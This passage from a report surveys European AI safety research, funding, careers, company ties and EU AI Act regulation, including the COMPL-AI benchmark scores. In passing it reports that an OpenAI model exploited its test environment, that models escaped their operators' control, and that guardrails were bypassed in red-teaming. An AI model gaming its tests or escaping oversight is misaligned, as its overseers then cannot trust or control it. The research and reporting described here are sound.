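Zhijing Jin, who co-led GovSim, also leads EuroSafeAI, according to its *AI Safety Research* page. EuroSafeAI's *Democracy Defense* page lists GovSim among its research on democracy, although GovSim simulates fishing and involves no voting. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) makes the connection clearer. It proposes using simulated societies to find out, for example, how many machine-written submissions a public consultation can take before it stops working.

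They describe government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, complaints and evidence, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and responds. AI could disrupt the loop in seven ways:

| Failure | What happens | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate loses variety | Partly a side effect of alignment training |
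| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that aim to please make each user's views harder to change | Partly a side effect of alignment training |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap comments and appeals overwhelm the officials who must read them | Happens even with aligned models |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to make than to check | Happens even with aligned models |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI reached an official decision | Alignment research could help in part |
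| Normative centralization | A government that buys an AI system also imports its developer's values | Partly a side effect of alignment training |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | Happens even with aligned models |

The congested bureaucracy shows how individually harmless outputs can add up to harm. Suppose that 1,000 citizens comment on a new law and AI tools add another 99,000 comments, all polite and relevant. A filter that correctly sorts 95% of each kind would let through 950 comments from citizens and 4,950 from AI tools. Only 16% of the comments officials read would come from citizens, and 50 citizens' comments would go unread. Sorting is harder in practice, because many citizens will have used AI to write their own comments.

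The evidence varies by failure. There are real cases of the epistemic flood, such as the fake phone calls in President Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in 2024. The support for belief reinforcement is less direct, because it shows that AI can change people's minds, not that it hardens the views they already hold. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment with 900 people in which giving GPT-4 personal information about its audience raised its odds of winning agreement by more than 80%. If half the audience would have agreed anyway, such an increase brings the share to about 64%.

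Most of these failures, unlike gradual disempowerment, do not require AI to replace people, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think all seven are already visible to some degree. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper for the ICML conference, makes much the same case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer the objection that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet, by arguing that societies may have years instead of decades to adapt and that AI may weaken the institutions they would need to do so.

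Their own best example gives some support to the optimists and to Jedlička. When fake advertisements with the faces of public figures spread in Taiwan, the government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens online, and an AI system summarised their proposals the same day. The resulting law made platforms liable for such advertisements, which fell by 94% within a year. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from the bleaker scenarios, though it is easier to ban fake advertisements than to prevent a slow loss of bargaining power.

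### Training, money or place?

Kulveit's training is a plausible source of the Prague group's interests. The Center for Theoretical Study lists complex network theory, information theory and ecology among the group's methods. MATS describes Kulveit as working on "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales" and as having modelled the Covid pandemic. Pandemics and gradual disempowerment are both dangers that come more from the connections between people than from any one person.

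The arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment* come more from economics, political history and the theory of cultural evolution than from physics, and the paper recommends complexity science mainly for future work. It credits earlier versions of the idea to researchers elsewhere, including Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who had described automated companies that trade with each other until nothing in their business depends on human well-being. Only two of the six authors belonged to the Prague group, and two others worked in Montreal and Toronto. The same six people published a version at ICML, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

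The paper's connection to Prague explains little about its content. Its economic figures are American, and its examples of countries that became democracies are South Korea and Taiwan. Jedlička, who also works in Prague, faults the paper for using too little sociology, so in this case the disagreement is between disciplines.

Training in causality, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, only weakly explains the work in Zurich, Tübingen and Toronto. Piatti and colleagues trace GovSim to the economics of shared resources and to moral psychology. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on political science and use causal methods mainly to check an AI system's decisions.

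Funding is harder to rule out as a reason for the choice of problem. GovSim, a game about cooperation, had support from the Cooperative AI Foundation and from German and Swiss public money. Jin held doctoral fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving helped pay for the 2026 paper. Yet Open Philanthropy also paid for robustness research in Tübingen, so sharing a donor did not lead everyone to the same problem. Working in the same city did not either, since Matthias Bethge of Tübingen worked on both the car detector in the snow and the paper on democracy.

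## Careers and company links: who moved, and who worked with frontier labs

Companies may also have influenced which problems researchers on the continent chose. A university group that tests frontier models needs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta to supply them, and its students may hope to work for one of these companies later. CVs and home pages record many of these ties, often with dates, which sometimes show whether a researcher changed topic before or after a move.

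### Contracts, contests and free computing

OpenAI pays outsiders for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Christian Schlarmann, a doctoral student of Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen, did this as a freelancer from September 2023 to March 2025, testing new models and features. Javier Rando, a doctoral student of Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, became a contractor in the company's Red Teaming Network in January 2024, according to his *CV*. Maksym Andriushchenko has red-teamed for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Foresight Institute. Of the links described here, these contracts are the most likely to have given researchers access to a model before its release.

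Schlarmann also helped OpenAI with PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. The test included his own Tübingen paper on the robustness of models that combine images and text, and he defined what would count as reproducing it.

Contests are open to people who have no contract with a frontier lab and no contacts there. More than 5,900 people entered OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge, for which OpenAI chose the problem. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), reports that a team led by Shuo Chen, of Volker Tresp's group in Munich, finished in the top 20 of more than 600. The team found ways around safety guardrails that rely on a model's reasoning.

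Internships can take people towards safety work or away from it. Rando spent the summer of 2024 on a safety team at Meta. Javier Abad, another ETH doctoral student, researches alignment, safety and privacy in Zurich, but worked on training image generators at Apple. At Google DeepMind, he worked on the later stages of training language models and on distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

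Other links involve less contact. Google paid for part of Andriushchenko's doctorate through a fellowship, and Abdelnabi's CV lists a 2023 grant of Google Cloud research credits. Companies also use academic benchmarks, without needing an agreement with the researchers who wrote them.

ETH and a company called Invariant jointly developed AgentDojo, the Zurich benchmark of hidden instructions. It later won a $50,000 prize from the Center for AI Safety in the United States, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). Edoardo Debenedetti and Tramèr then developed CaMeL, a defence against such instructions, with eight co-authors. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had been at Google when he and Tramèr worked with the Tübingen team on checking attacks.

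### Ten careers

The ten people in this table all did at least part of their training on the continent after 2020. They come from the groups and papers already described, plus the Munich contest team and Abad, and each has a public record of at least one later career step or company link. This convenience sample favours people with good websites and well-known employers, includes many security researchers, and would miss anyone who quietly gave up research.

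| Researcher | Trained at | Later or latest known position | Did the topic change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javier Rando | ETH Zurich | Anthropic | Partly, towards security |
| Edoardo Debenedetti | ETH Zurich | AI Sequrity Company | No |
| Roland Zimmermann | Tübingen | Google DeepMind | Similar methods, newer systems |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Tübingen | Founded Apollo Research in London | Unclear |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | CISPA, Saarbrücken | Microsoft in Cambridge, then Tübingen | It became broader |
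| Maksym Andriushchenko | Saarland, Tübingen, EPFL | Tübingen | Yes, before the move |
| Alexander Panfilov | Tübingen | Still in Tübingen, with a Meta internship planned for 2026 | Yes, before the internship |
| Christian Schlarmann | Tübingen | Still in Tübingen | No |
| Javier Abad | ETH Zurich | Still in Zurich | Only during company stays |
| Shuo Chen | Munich | In Munich in 2025 | No move |

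Six of the ten were still at continental institutes when last recorded. This may overstate retention, because four of them (Schlarmann, Abad, Panfilov and Chen) were still early in their careers and may not have had to choose yet whether to stay. The other six people are too few to estimate a retention rate. Four of them went to companies or a new research organisation, and only Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko now lead groups on the continent.

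Rando's case allows the closest comparison, because there are two versions of his home page. On the earlier one, he listed five interests as a doctoral student, including large-scale red-teaming, dangerous new capabilities, the effects of language models on human behaviour, and how to supervise systems more intelligent than people. On the later one, written after he joined Anthropic, he still listed red-teaming, along with models' offensive capabilities. He no longer listed supervision or human behaviour, and had added data poisoning and the security of agents.

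The new topics could reflect Anthropic's priorities, but Rando may have brought his interest in the security of agents from Zurich, where Tramèr's group was already working on it in 2024. He was also already worried about advanced AI as a doctoral student. In a statement from that time on the Future of Life Institute's page *Javier Rando*, he expressed concern about controlling something more intelligent than people and about "gradually disempowering ourselves" by relying on it too much.

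After changing employer, Debenedetti continued to work on the subject of AgentDojo, and describes this research as prompt injection and the security of agents. Zimmermann, who had tested attacks on image classifiers in Tübingen, became one of four Google DeepMind mentors in a MATS stream on red-teaming detectors that check a model's internals for signs of bad behaviour. As in the Tübingen work, the aim is to find out whether a defence survives a determined attacker.

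Panfilov is a student in that stream, and his interests changed while he was living mostly in Tübingen. He writes that he loves jailbreaks but now spends more time on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. He describes himself as an "AI doomer" for "roughly four days a week". He had already co-written a paper on AI control with his Tübingen supervisors, Jonas Geiping and Andriushchenko, when he announced in December 2025 that he would join MATS, so the programme may not explain the change.

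Andriushchenko had also turned from image classifiers to language models before he changed institutes. In 2025 he returned to Tübingen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he had done his master's degree at Saarland University and the University of Tübingen. He now mentors for MATS himself, on topics that include scheming and agent foundations, so people elsewhere can work on the Tübingen group's problems without moving there.

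Abdelnabi's interests widened more gradually. In 2022 she gave a talk on checking whether images had been taken out of context. Her work on hidden instructions followed in 2023, and she added deceptive alignment to her published list of topics after working at Microsoft in Cambridge. Her time in Britain may have contributed, but researchers who never left the continent took up similar questions.

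Only one of the ten careers shows a possible influence from local industry. Before his doctorate, Schlarmann spent a year at Mercedes-Benz in Stuttgart, training neural networks to predict when production machines would fail. His later research on images and text has no evident connection with cars or factories.

### Working away from the hubs

People with fewer connections had a harder time. On the forum LessWrong, a user called Antb wrote that they wanted to do a doctorate in alignment but had found no academic research on it in Spain. Moving to the United States or Britain would have been too difficult, so Antb asked for a collaborator, a mentor or "simply someone to talk about AI stuff".

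A Spanish reader called Pablo, who worked part-time for the alignment organisation FAR.ai, replied with several names. Two were full-time alignment researchers, at FAR.ai and Redwood Research, and another led Epoch AI, which mostly did forecasting. None of those jobs involved supervising doctoral students at a Spanish university. The best prospect was José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who divided his time between Valencia and Cambridge and to whom Pablo offered an introduction. A couple of professors in Madrid might also be sympathetic, but might not want to make alignment their main field.

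Antb's problem was therefore partly a lack of information that a network such as ENAIS could easily supply, and partly a shortage of supervisors. Antb specialised in software security, and Abdelnabi and Tramèr had entered AI safety from the same background, but a student who searched only for "alignment" could easily overlook a security group. A student willing to move within the EU would also have had more choice than one who had to stay in Spain.

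Brexit made it harder for EU citizens to work in London, the nearest hub, because most have needed a visa to take a job there since free movement ended. In 2025, an organiser planning a European network from Zurich complained that Britain had made both travel and work much harder for people from the rest of Europe, and described researchers outside London and Berkeley as scattered. The organiser wanted funding for the network, and the complaint does not show how many people turned down a job or failed to get a visa.

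A well-connected student can still take part in events in London without living there. Panfilov joined a hackathon at a London safety office in 2025 and gave two talks in the city in February 2026. He has also spoken at EPFL and at a Google seminar on red-teaming. These trips require a supervisor with contacts and someone to pay for the travel, and Antb had neither.

Not everyone on the continent feels isolated. Andrei Baroian, who does research with Tramèr's group in Zurich, says people there follow the latest AI news and discuss it every day at lunch. In Calculemus' *Frontier talks*, he calls the group international, relaxed and serious. His interviewer describes ETH Zurich as one of the liveliest places in Europe for AI research. Distance from San Francisco probably matters less to someone in a city with many AI researchers than to a lone student in Spain.

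### Offices on the continent

Frontier labs have also come to the continent. The dates for Anthropic are the best documented:

| City | Date | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | February 2025 (head announced) | Research |
| Paris and Munich | Late 2025 (announced) | Sales, partnerships and policy |
| Milan | May 2026 | Work with Italian companies and developers |

The Zurich office is the only one of the four that Anthropic presents as a centre for research. Its head, Neil Houlsby, had spent ten years at Google DeepMind, according to Euronews (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, promised a team working on "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI", as quoted by Greater Zurich Area, which promotes the region to businesses. This is weak evidence that anyone there works on safety, because it is a statement of intent and its wording could cover alignment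 or almost any other research that a company wants to call responsible.

The Zurich office was also small. Later in 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 new European jobs and planned to put most of them in Dublin and London. By May 2026 the London office had about 200 staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic expands its European footprint with new offices in Paris and Munich* links the newer offices to sales, which had grown more than ninefold in a year in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A doctoral student in Paris or Munich who wants to do alignment research at Anthropic may therefore still have to move.

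Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Hires Ex-Google AI Expert to Lead New Swiss Office* reports that OpenAI had offices in Zurich, Paris and Brussels by the time Houlsby's appointment became public. This business report is weak evidence about the Zurich office and provides no evidence about safety research there.

The order of events suggests that Zurich's researchers attracted the companies, at least in Anthropic's case. Tramèr's group published AgentDojo in 2024, the year before Anthropic's office opened, so the office cannot explain the group's choice of subject. Kaplan cited the city's standing in AI research as a reason for going there. The office could still affect later choices, because a graduate can now join a frontier lab without leaving Zurich.

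### What access may cost

Working with a company can make research more useful. A red-teamer may find a model's faults while the company can still fix them, whereas an academic who tests only public models finds faults after millions of people have started using the model. Academics who have contact with companies also learn which defences are in use, so they don't devote a doctorate to attacking one that nobody has adopted.

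Researchers may avoid questions their sponsors would dislike. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It examined the records of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants, student funding and past jobs from such companies, and reports that 58% of AI ethics faculty were looking to them for money. It argues that this funding lets the companies influence what academics study. But all four universities are in North America, and past funding does not show that anybody changed a research question. The paper also acknowledges that technology companies fund AI researchers who never write about ethics.

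By a similar test, at least seven of the ten people in the table have been funded or employed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Apple, or had arranged an internship with one of them. Some of the ten were included partly because of their company links, so this share is not an estimate for the continent. The table does show that a researcher can stay at a public institute in Tübingen or Zurich and still have close ties to the companies whose models they study.

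Despite those ties, AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko co-led, exposed embarrassing weaknesses in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But such findings can also help a company by identifying faults it can fix. A company has less reason to pay for research on whether it should train a more capable model at all, or whether its business depends on people giving up too much control. CVs would not show whether students avoid those questions in the hope of a job.

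Sympathy for a company can have a similar effect, even when no money is involved. Baroian says that everyone in the Zurich group is a big fan of Claude and Anthropic, "almost as a culture", and links this to the group's focus on security. He may be exaggerating how widely the group shares this view. People who admire a company can still enjoy breaking its models, but they may be slower to doubt its account of which risks matter most.

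The public needs experts who understand the companies and can criticise them. Science Media Center Germany's *Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D* lists him among its experts for a July 2026 press briefing, after an OpenAI model exploited a weakness in its test environment. His experience of testing OpenAI's models made him better qualified to comment, but it was also a connection that readers would want to know about.

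### Facebook and the Munich ethics institute

The best-documented dispute about company money on the continent concerns AI ethics, which a broad definition of safety includes when it deals with harm from AI. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, which was to cover subjects including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019) called the institute independent but added that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals".

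Critics objected to that offer. Williams (2019) argued in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence…?* that even benign advice could threaten the institute's independence if it influenced the choice of subjects. Julia Powles, a technology-law scholar at the University of Western Australia, pointed out that Facebook raised some of the hardest ethical questions about AI, and called it a "smart strategy" to fund research that helped protect its business. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is funding an ethics institute in Munich"), Chris Köver described the donation as successful marketing for the company, which on this view benefited from the announcement whatever the researchers later found.

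The university replied that researchers could ignore Facebook's advice and that the company would have no seat on the advisory board. Christoph Lütge, the institute's director, called the money a gift with "no obligations whatsoever" in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*. He compared the arrangement to his time on a German government committee on self-driving cars, where carmakers had also wanted outside help with ethical problems they could not solve alone.

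In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government whether it knew the contract's contents and what the wording was. The science ministry answered that it did not have the exact text, but said any influence by Facebook was impossible, relying on the university's assurances, its codes of conduct and the planned advisory board, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). Osgyan also asked about Facebook's dispute with the federal justice authorities over Germany's law on illegal online content, and the ministry replied that the resulting fine had nothing to do with the donation.

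The contract did contain at least one condition, which Christian Kreiss, a professor in Aalen, criticised in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director. This did not let the company reject a paper or dictate a result, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money came without conditions. A funder that helps decide who leads an institute may never need to interfere with the research. In the interview, for example, Lütge preferred ethical guidelines to early regulation, a position that many technology companies would welcome, though he may well have held it before Facebook offered any money.

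The institute's first six projects show no clear sign of interference. Two concerned hate speech, fake news and other bad behaviour online, subjects on which Facebook was under pressure. One was to study how platforms' algorithms might spread such material and who was responsible, and its findings could have been unwelcome to the company. The other looked for ways to persuade people who spread fake news to reconsider, which puts more of the burden on users. The remaining four covered self-driving cars, medical decisions, regulation and factory work, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019).

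IEAI has since found other backers. Its list of past and current supporters includes Meta (formerly Facebook), IBM, Fujitsu, the insurer Munich Re, the German research ministry and the EU's Horizon programme.

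## Official records: how European regulation and research affected each other

The EU is an unusual funder of research because it also writes laws that AI companies must obey, and needs researchers to work out what those laws mean in practice. It could therefore influence research it doesn't fund. Researchers also helped write some of the rules.

### Seven requirements from 2019

In April 2019 a group of experts chosen by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published voluntary guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Later research and legislation kept the wording. ELSA, one of the winners of the Commission's call for a European AI "lighthouse", has three research programmes that match the first three requirements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats the requirements as principles in its preamble. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024)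 sorts a set of tests for language models under six of the seven requirements.

| Requirement in 2019 | Research programme in ELSA | What COMPL-AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Yes | Nothing |
| Technical robustness and safety | Yes | Consistency, resistance to attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | Yes | Training data, memorised books and personal details |
| Transparency | No | Ability, confidence, admitting to being an AI, watermarks |
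| Diversity and fairness | No | Biased and discriminatory answers |
| Social and environmental well-being | No | Toxic text, energy use |
| Accountability | No | Nothing, as the Act does not define it |

ELSA has a programme devoted to human oversight, but Guldimann and colleagues left the principle out of their test suite. They read it as a rule about how organisations use AI and found nothing in it to test in a language model. Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that two groups study the same thing.

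### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a failure could do serious harm across the EU. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computing is

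operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold of 10^25. A single modern AI chip, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need nearly 800 years to reach the threshold. The agents in PostTrainBench, the Tübingen test of automated research, had one chip for ten hours. The threshold therefore applies to a few large companies and hardly ever to a university.

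A company with such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and other attacks.

The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used only for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A professor in Saarbrücken can therefore train a deliberately deceptive model without the duties of a company that sells one. The Act can put pressure on academic research only indirectly, through what companies and officials need.

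The Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and academics help to decide what that is. If a group in Tübingen publishes a stronger attack, a company that relies on an older one may find it harder to argue that its evaluation is good enough.

Most of the duties for general-purpose models now apply, but the EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act:

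| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring, take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postpones many duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
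| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or of children, takes effect |
| 2027 and 2028 | New deadlines for high-risk systems |

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include software that marks exams, sorts job applications or keeps critical infrastructure safe. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which are the properties studied in the older, engineering tradition of safety research. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports the postponed deadlines, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. With the postponement, the law in December 2026 puts more immediate pressure on questions about frontier models than on the reliability of ordinary AI products, the reverse of what the 2019 guidelines might lead one to expect.

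The European Commission's AI Office can ask for documents, demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

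According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about monitoring comes from research on loss of control, and a reader of the 2019 guidelines would not have predicted that officials would ask companies about it seven years later.

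### Thirteen people write a code

The Act states the duties in a few general sentences. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them, and the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead its drafting. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the announcement, which gives each expert's country and current work. The table sorts the experts by the location of their home institution in September 2024.

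| Working group | Continental Europe | United Kingdom | North America | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Risk assessment and evaluations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Technical risk mitigation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies' internal governance | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The announcement lists an EU country beside ten of the 13 names, but only four of the 13 worked at a continental institution. Five of those ten had posts in Oxford, Ottawa, Washington or Stanford. Counting Markus Anderljung as North American is a matter of judgement, since the announcement mentions his fellowship at a Washington think tank but his earlier jobs were in Britain and Sweden.

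Six people led the two groups on technical risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal chaired the group on mitigation, and Daniel Privitera, who runs a policy nonprofit in Berlin, was a vice-chair. Two of the other leaders had helped build the British government's AI Safety Institute. None of the six came from the technical groups in Tübingen, Zurich, Lausanne, Saarbrücken or Prague, which had published many of the continent's attacks and benchmarks.

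This may reflect who applied as much as whom the Commission preferred, because chairing a committee for most of a year is a poor use of time for someone who needs to publish. The selection also favoured people with experience of government. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament complained at the time about a different issue, the leaders' international expertise.

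Others could take part without leading the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the first consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and were due to finish in April 2025, but the final version arrived on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). CeSIA, the Paris safety centre, contributed to all three drafting rounds. According to the CV of CeSIA's director, Ségerie, the final draft included some of the centre's recommendations word for word. The CV does not identify them, so it is hard to tell whether they changed companies' duties or only the wording.

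Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta did not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Code covers general-purpose models. For other AI products, the Act relies heavily on harmonised standards written by bodies such as the European Committee for Standardization, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A carmaker or hospital supplier could follow a standard instead of interpreting the law itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 tied the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems to the readiness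 of these standards. Until the standards exist, researchers who measure robustness have no official threshold to test against.

### A scientific panel with a passport rule

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their main subject as general-purpose AI. Most work in academia, and their fields include evaluating models' capabilities, technical ways to reduce risk and the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*.

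The law sets a quota by nationality. At least four-fifths of the experts must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, under the regulation reproduced by SpringLex (2025). On a panel of 60, that means

60 × 4/5 = 48 experts

Citizens of all other countries, including Switzerland, Britain and the United States, share the remaining 12 places. The rule for choosing EU advisers is based on citizenship rather than workplace, so a German professor in Zurich counts towards the 48 but a Swiss professor in Tübingen does not.

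Despite Brexit, three Cambridge researchers joined the panel. According to the university, they include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair, and José Hernández-Orallo, who also works in Valencia.

Panel members may not work for a company that provides AI models or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This protects their independence, but some of the people who know frontier models best learned about them under such contracts, including the Tübingen and Zurich researchers who have tested models for OpenAI. They would have to finish that work before joining. The AI Office faces the same problem with outside testers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the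 office held on the qualifications and independence these testers need.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their operators' control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists these topics but not the experts' conclusions. The Paris and Lugano researchers who wrote about agents with a "delusion box" in 2011 could discuss such problems only in theory, whereas an EU advisory body now meets about real incidents, partly because companies and journalists have reported many of them this year.

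### CeSIA, the AI Office and INESIA

The AI Office also pays outside groups to study particular risks. CeSIA is an official evaluator from 2026 to 2028 for Lot 4 of an AI Office contract, the lot that covers harmful manipulation. Its partners are Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and its part is mainly risk modelling, which means working out how a harm could happen and how likely it is.

This is the best example in the official records of regulation changing what a continental group studies. CeSIA's main technical project had been its BELLS benchmark. The publications on Ségerie's CV concern safeguards, evaluation methods and international agreements, and none has manipulation in its title. The contract gave a team of seven a reason to work on a new subject for up to three years. But CeSIA presumably chose to bid for this lot, and may already have been interested in the subject.

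CeSIA also campaigns for strict enforcement. With two other nonprofits and several politicians and researchers, it wrote to EU leaders asking them to use the full range of penalties in the AI Act. According to Uuk, they point out in the letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The argument is sensible, but CeSIA earns money by evaluating models and would benefit if the EU bought more evaluations.

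The influence of donors is hard to separate from that of law here. Jaan Tallinn's fund backed CeSIA in the year that drafting of the Code began. It has also backed SaferAI, which co-organised a similar appeal before the Commission's powers took effect. A private donor helped to pay for groups that advise on a law, and the law then created paid work for one of them.

France joined an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, alongside the Commission, according to ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut*. Early the next year, the French government launched INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA connects existing public bodies, including the testing laboratory LNE and the computing institute Inria. CeSIA had advised the government on a national evaluation body and had close links with LNE, but the idea was already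 circulating, since Britain and the United States had such institutes.

### COMPL-AI: turning a law into a score

COMPL-AI is the clearest example of research that exists because of the AI Act. Its 12 authors came from ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, and LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. They wanted to turn the Act's broad language into tests that anyone could run on a language model. Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH who founded INSAIT, connected the two institutes.

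The procedure is easiest to follow with one article of the Act:

1. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave, including with "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake".
2. The team turned this into a technical requirement, which they called cyberattack resilience.
3. They could examine only the language model, not the product around it, so they narrowed the requirement to jailbreaks and prompt injection.
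4. They chose two existing benchmarks. One uses hand-written attacks that try to take over the model or extract its secret instructions, and the other checks whether the model keeps to a rule in 14 scenarios.
5. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the results.

They repeated this for the other articles and ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. The launch statement, Business Wire's *ETH Zurich INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI Launch the First EU AI Act*, puts the number of benchmarks in the whole framework at 27 and presents the framework as a starting point for the Code's working groups. The table shows six of the models, all now several generations old.

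| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Diversity and fairness | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Yi-34B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
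| Llama 2-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Small models were much easier to confuse or attack than large ones. No model did well on fairness, which Guldimann and colleagues blamed on developers' focus on capabilities. They also concluded that no model fully complied with the Act, mainly because companies published too little about their training, a problem that benchmarks cannot fix.

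#### What the averages hide

Guldimann and colleagues regard the tests behind the near-perfect privacy scores as largely ineffective. They had no access to most models' training data, so they had to guess which books and personal details a model might have memorised. The test for personal details found none in any model, so every model scored 1. A model's 1.00 still counts as much in the overall score as its result for robustness, which is how Mistral-7B reached 0.72 overall with only 0.40 for robustness and safety.

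The transparency scores have the opposite problem. The Act requires companies to mark machine-made text so that software can recognise it. No model had such a watermark in 2024, so all of them scored zero on that item. For GPT-4 Turbo, the zero was averaged with three other results:

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.71

The team could not run one of these tests on Claude 3 Opus, so its zero was averaged with only two:

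(0.91 + 1.00 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.64

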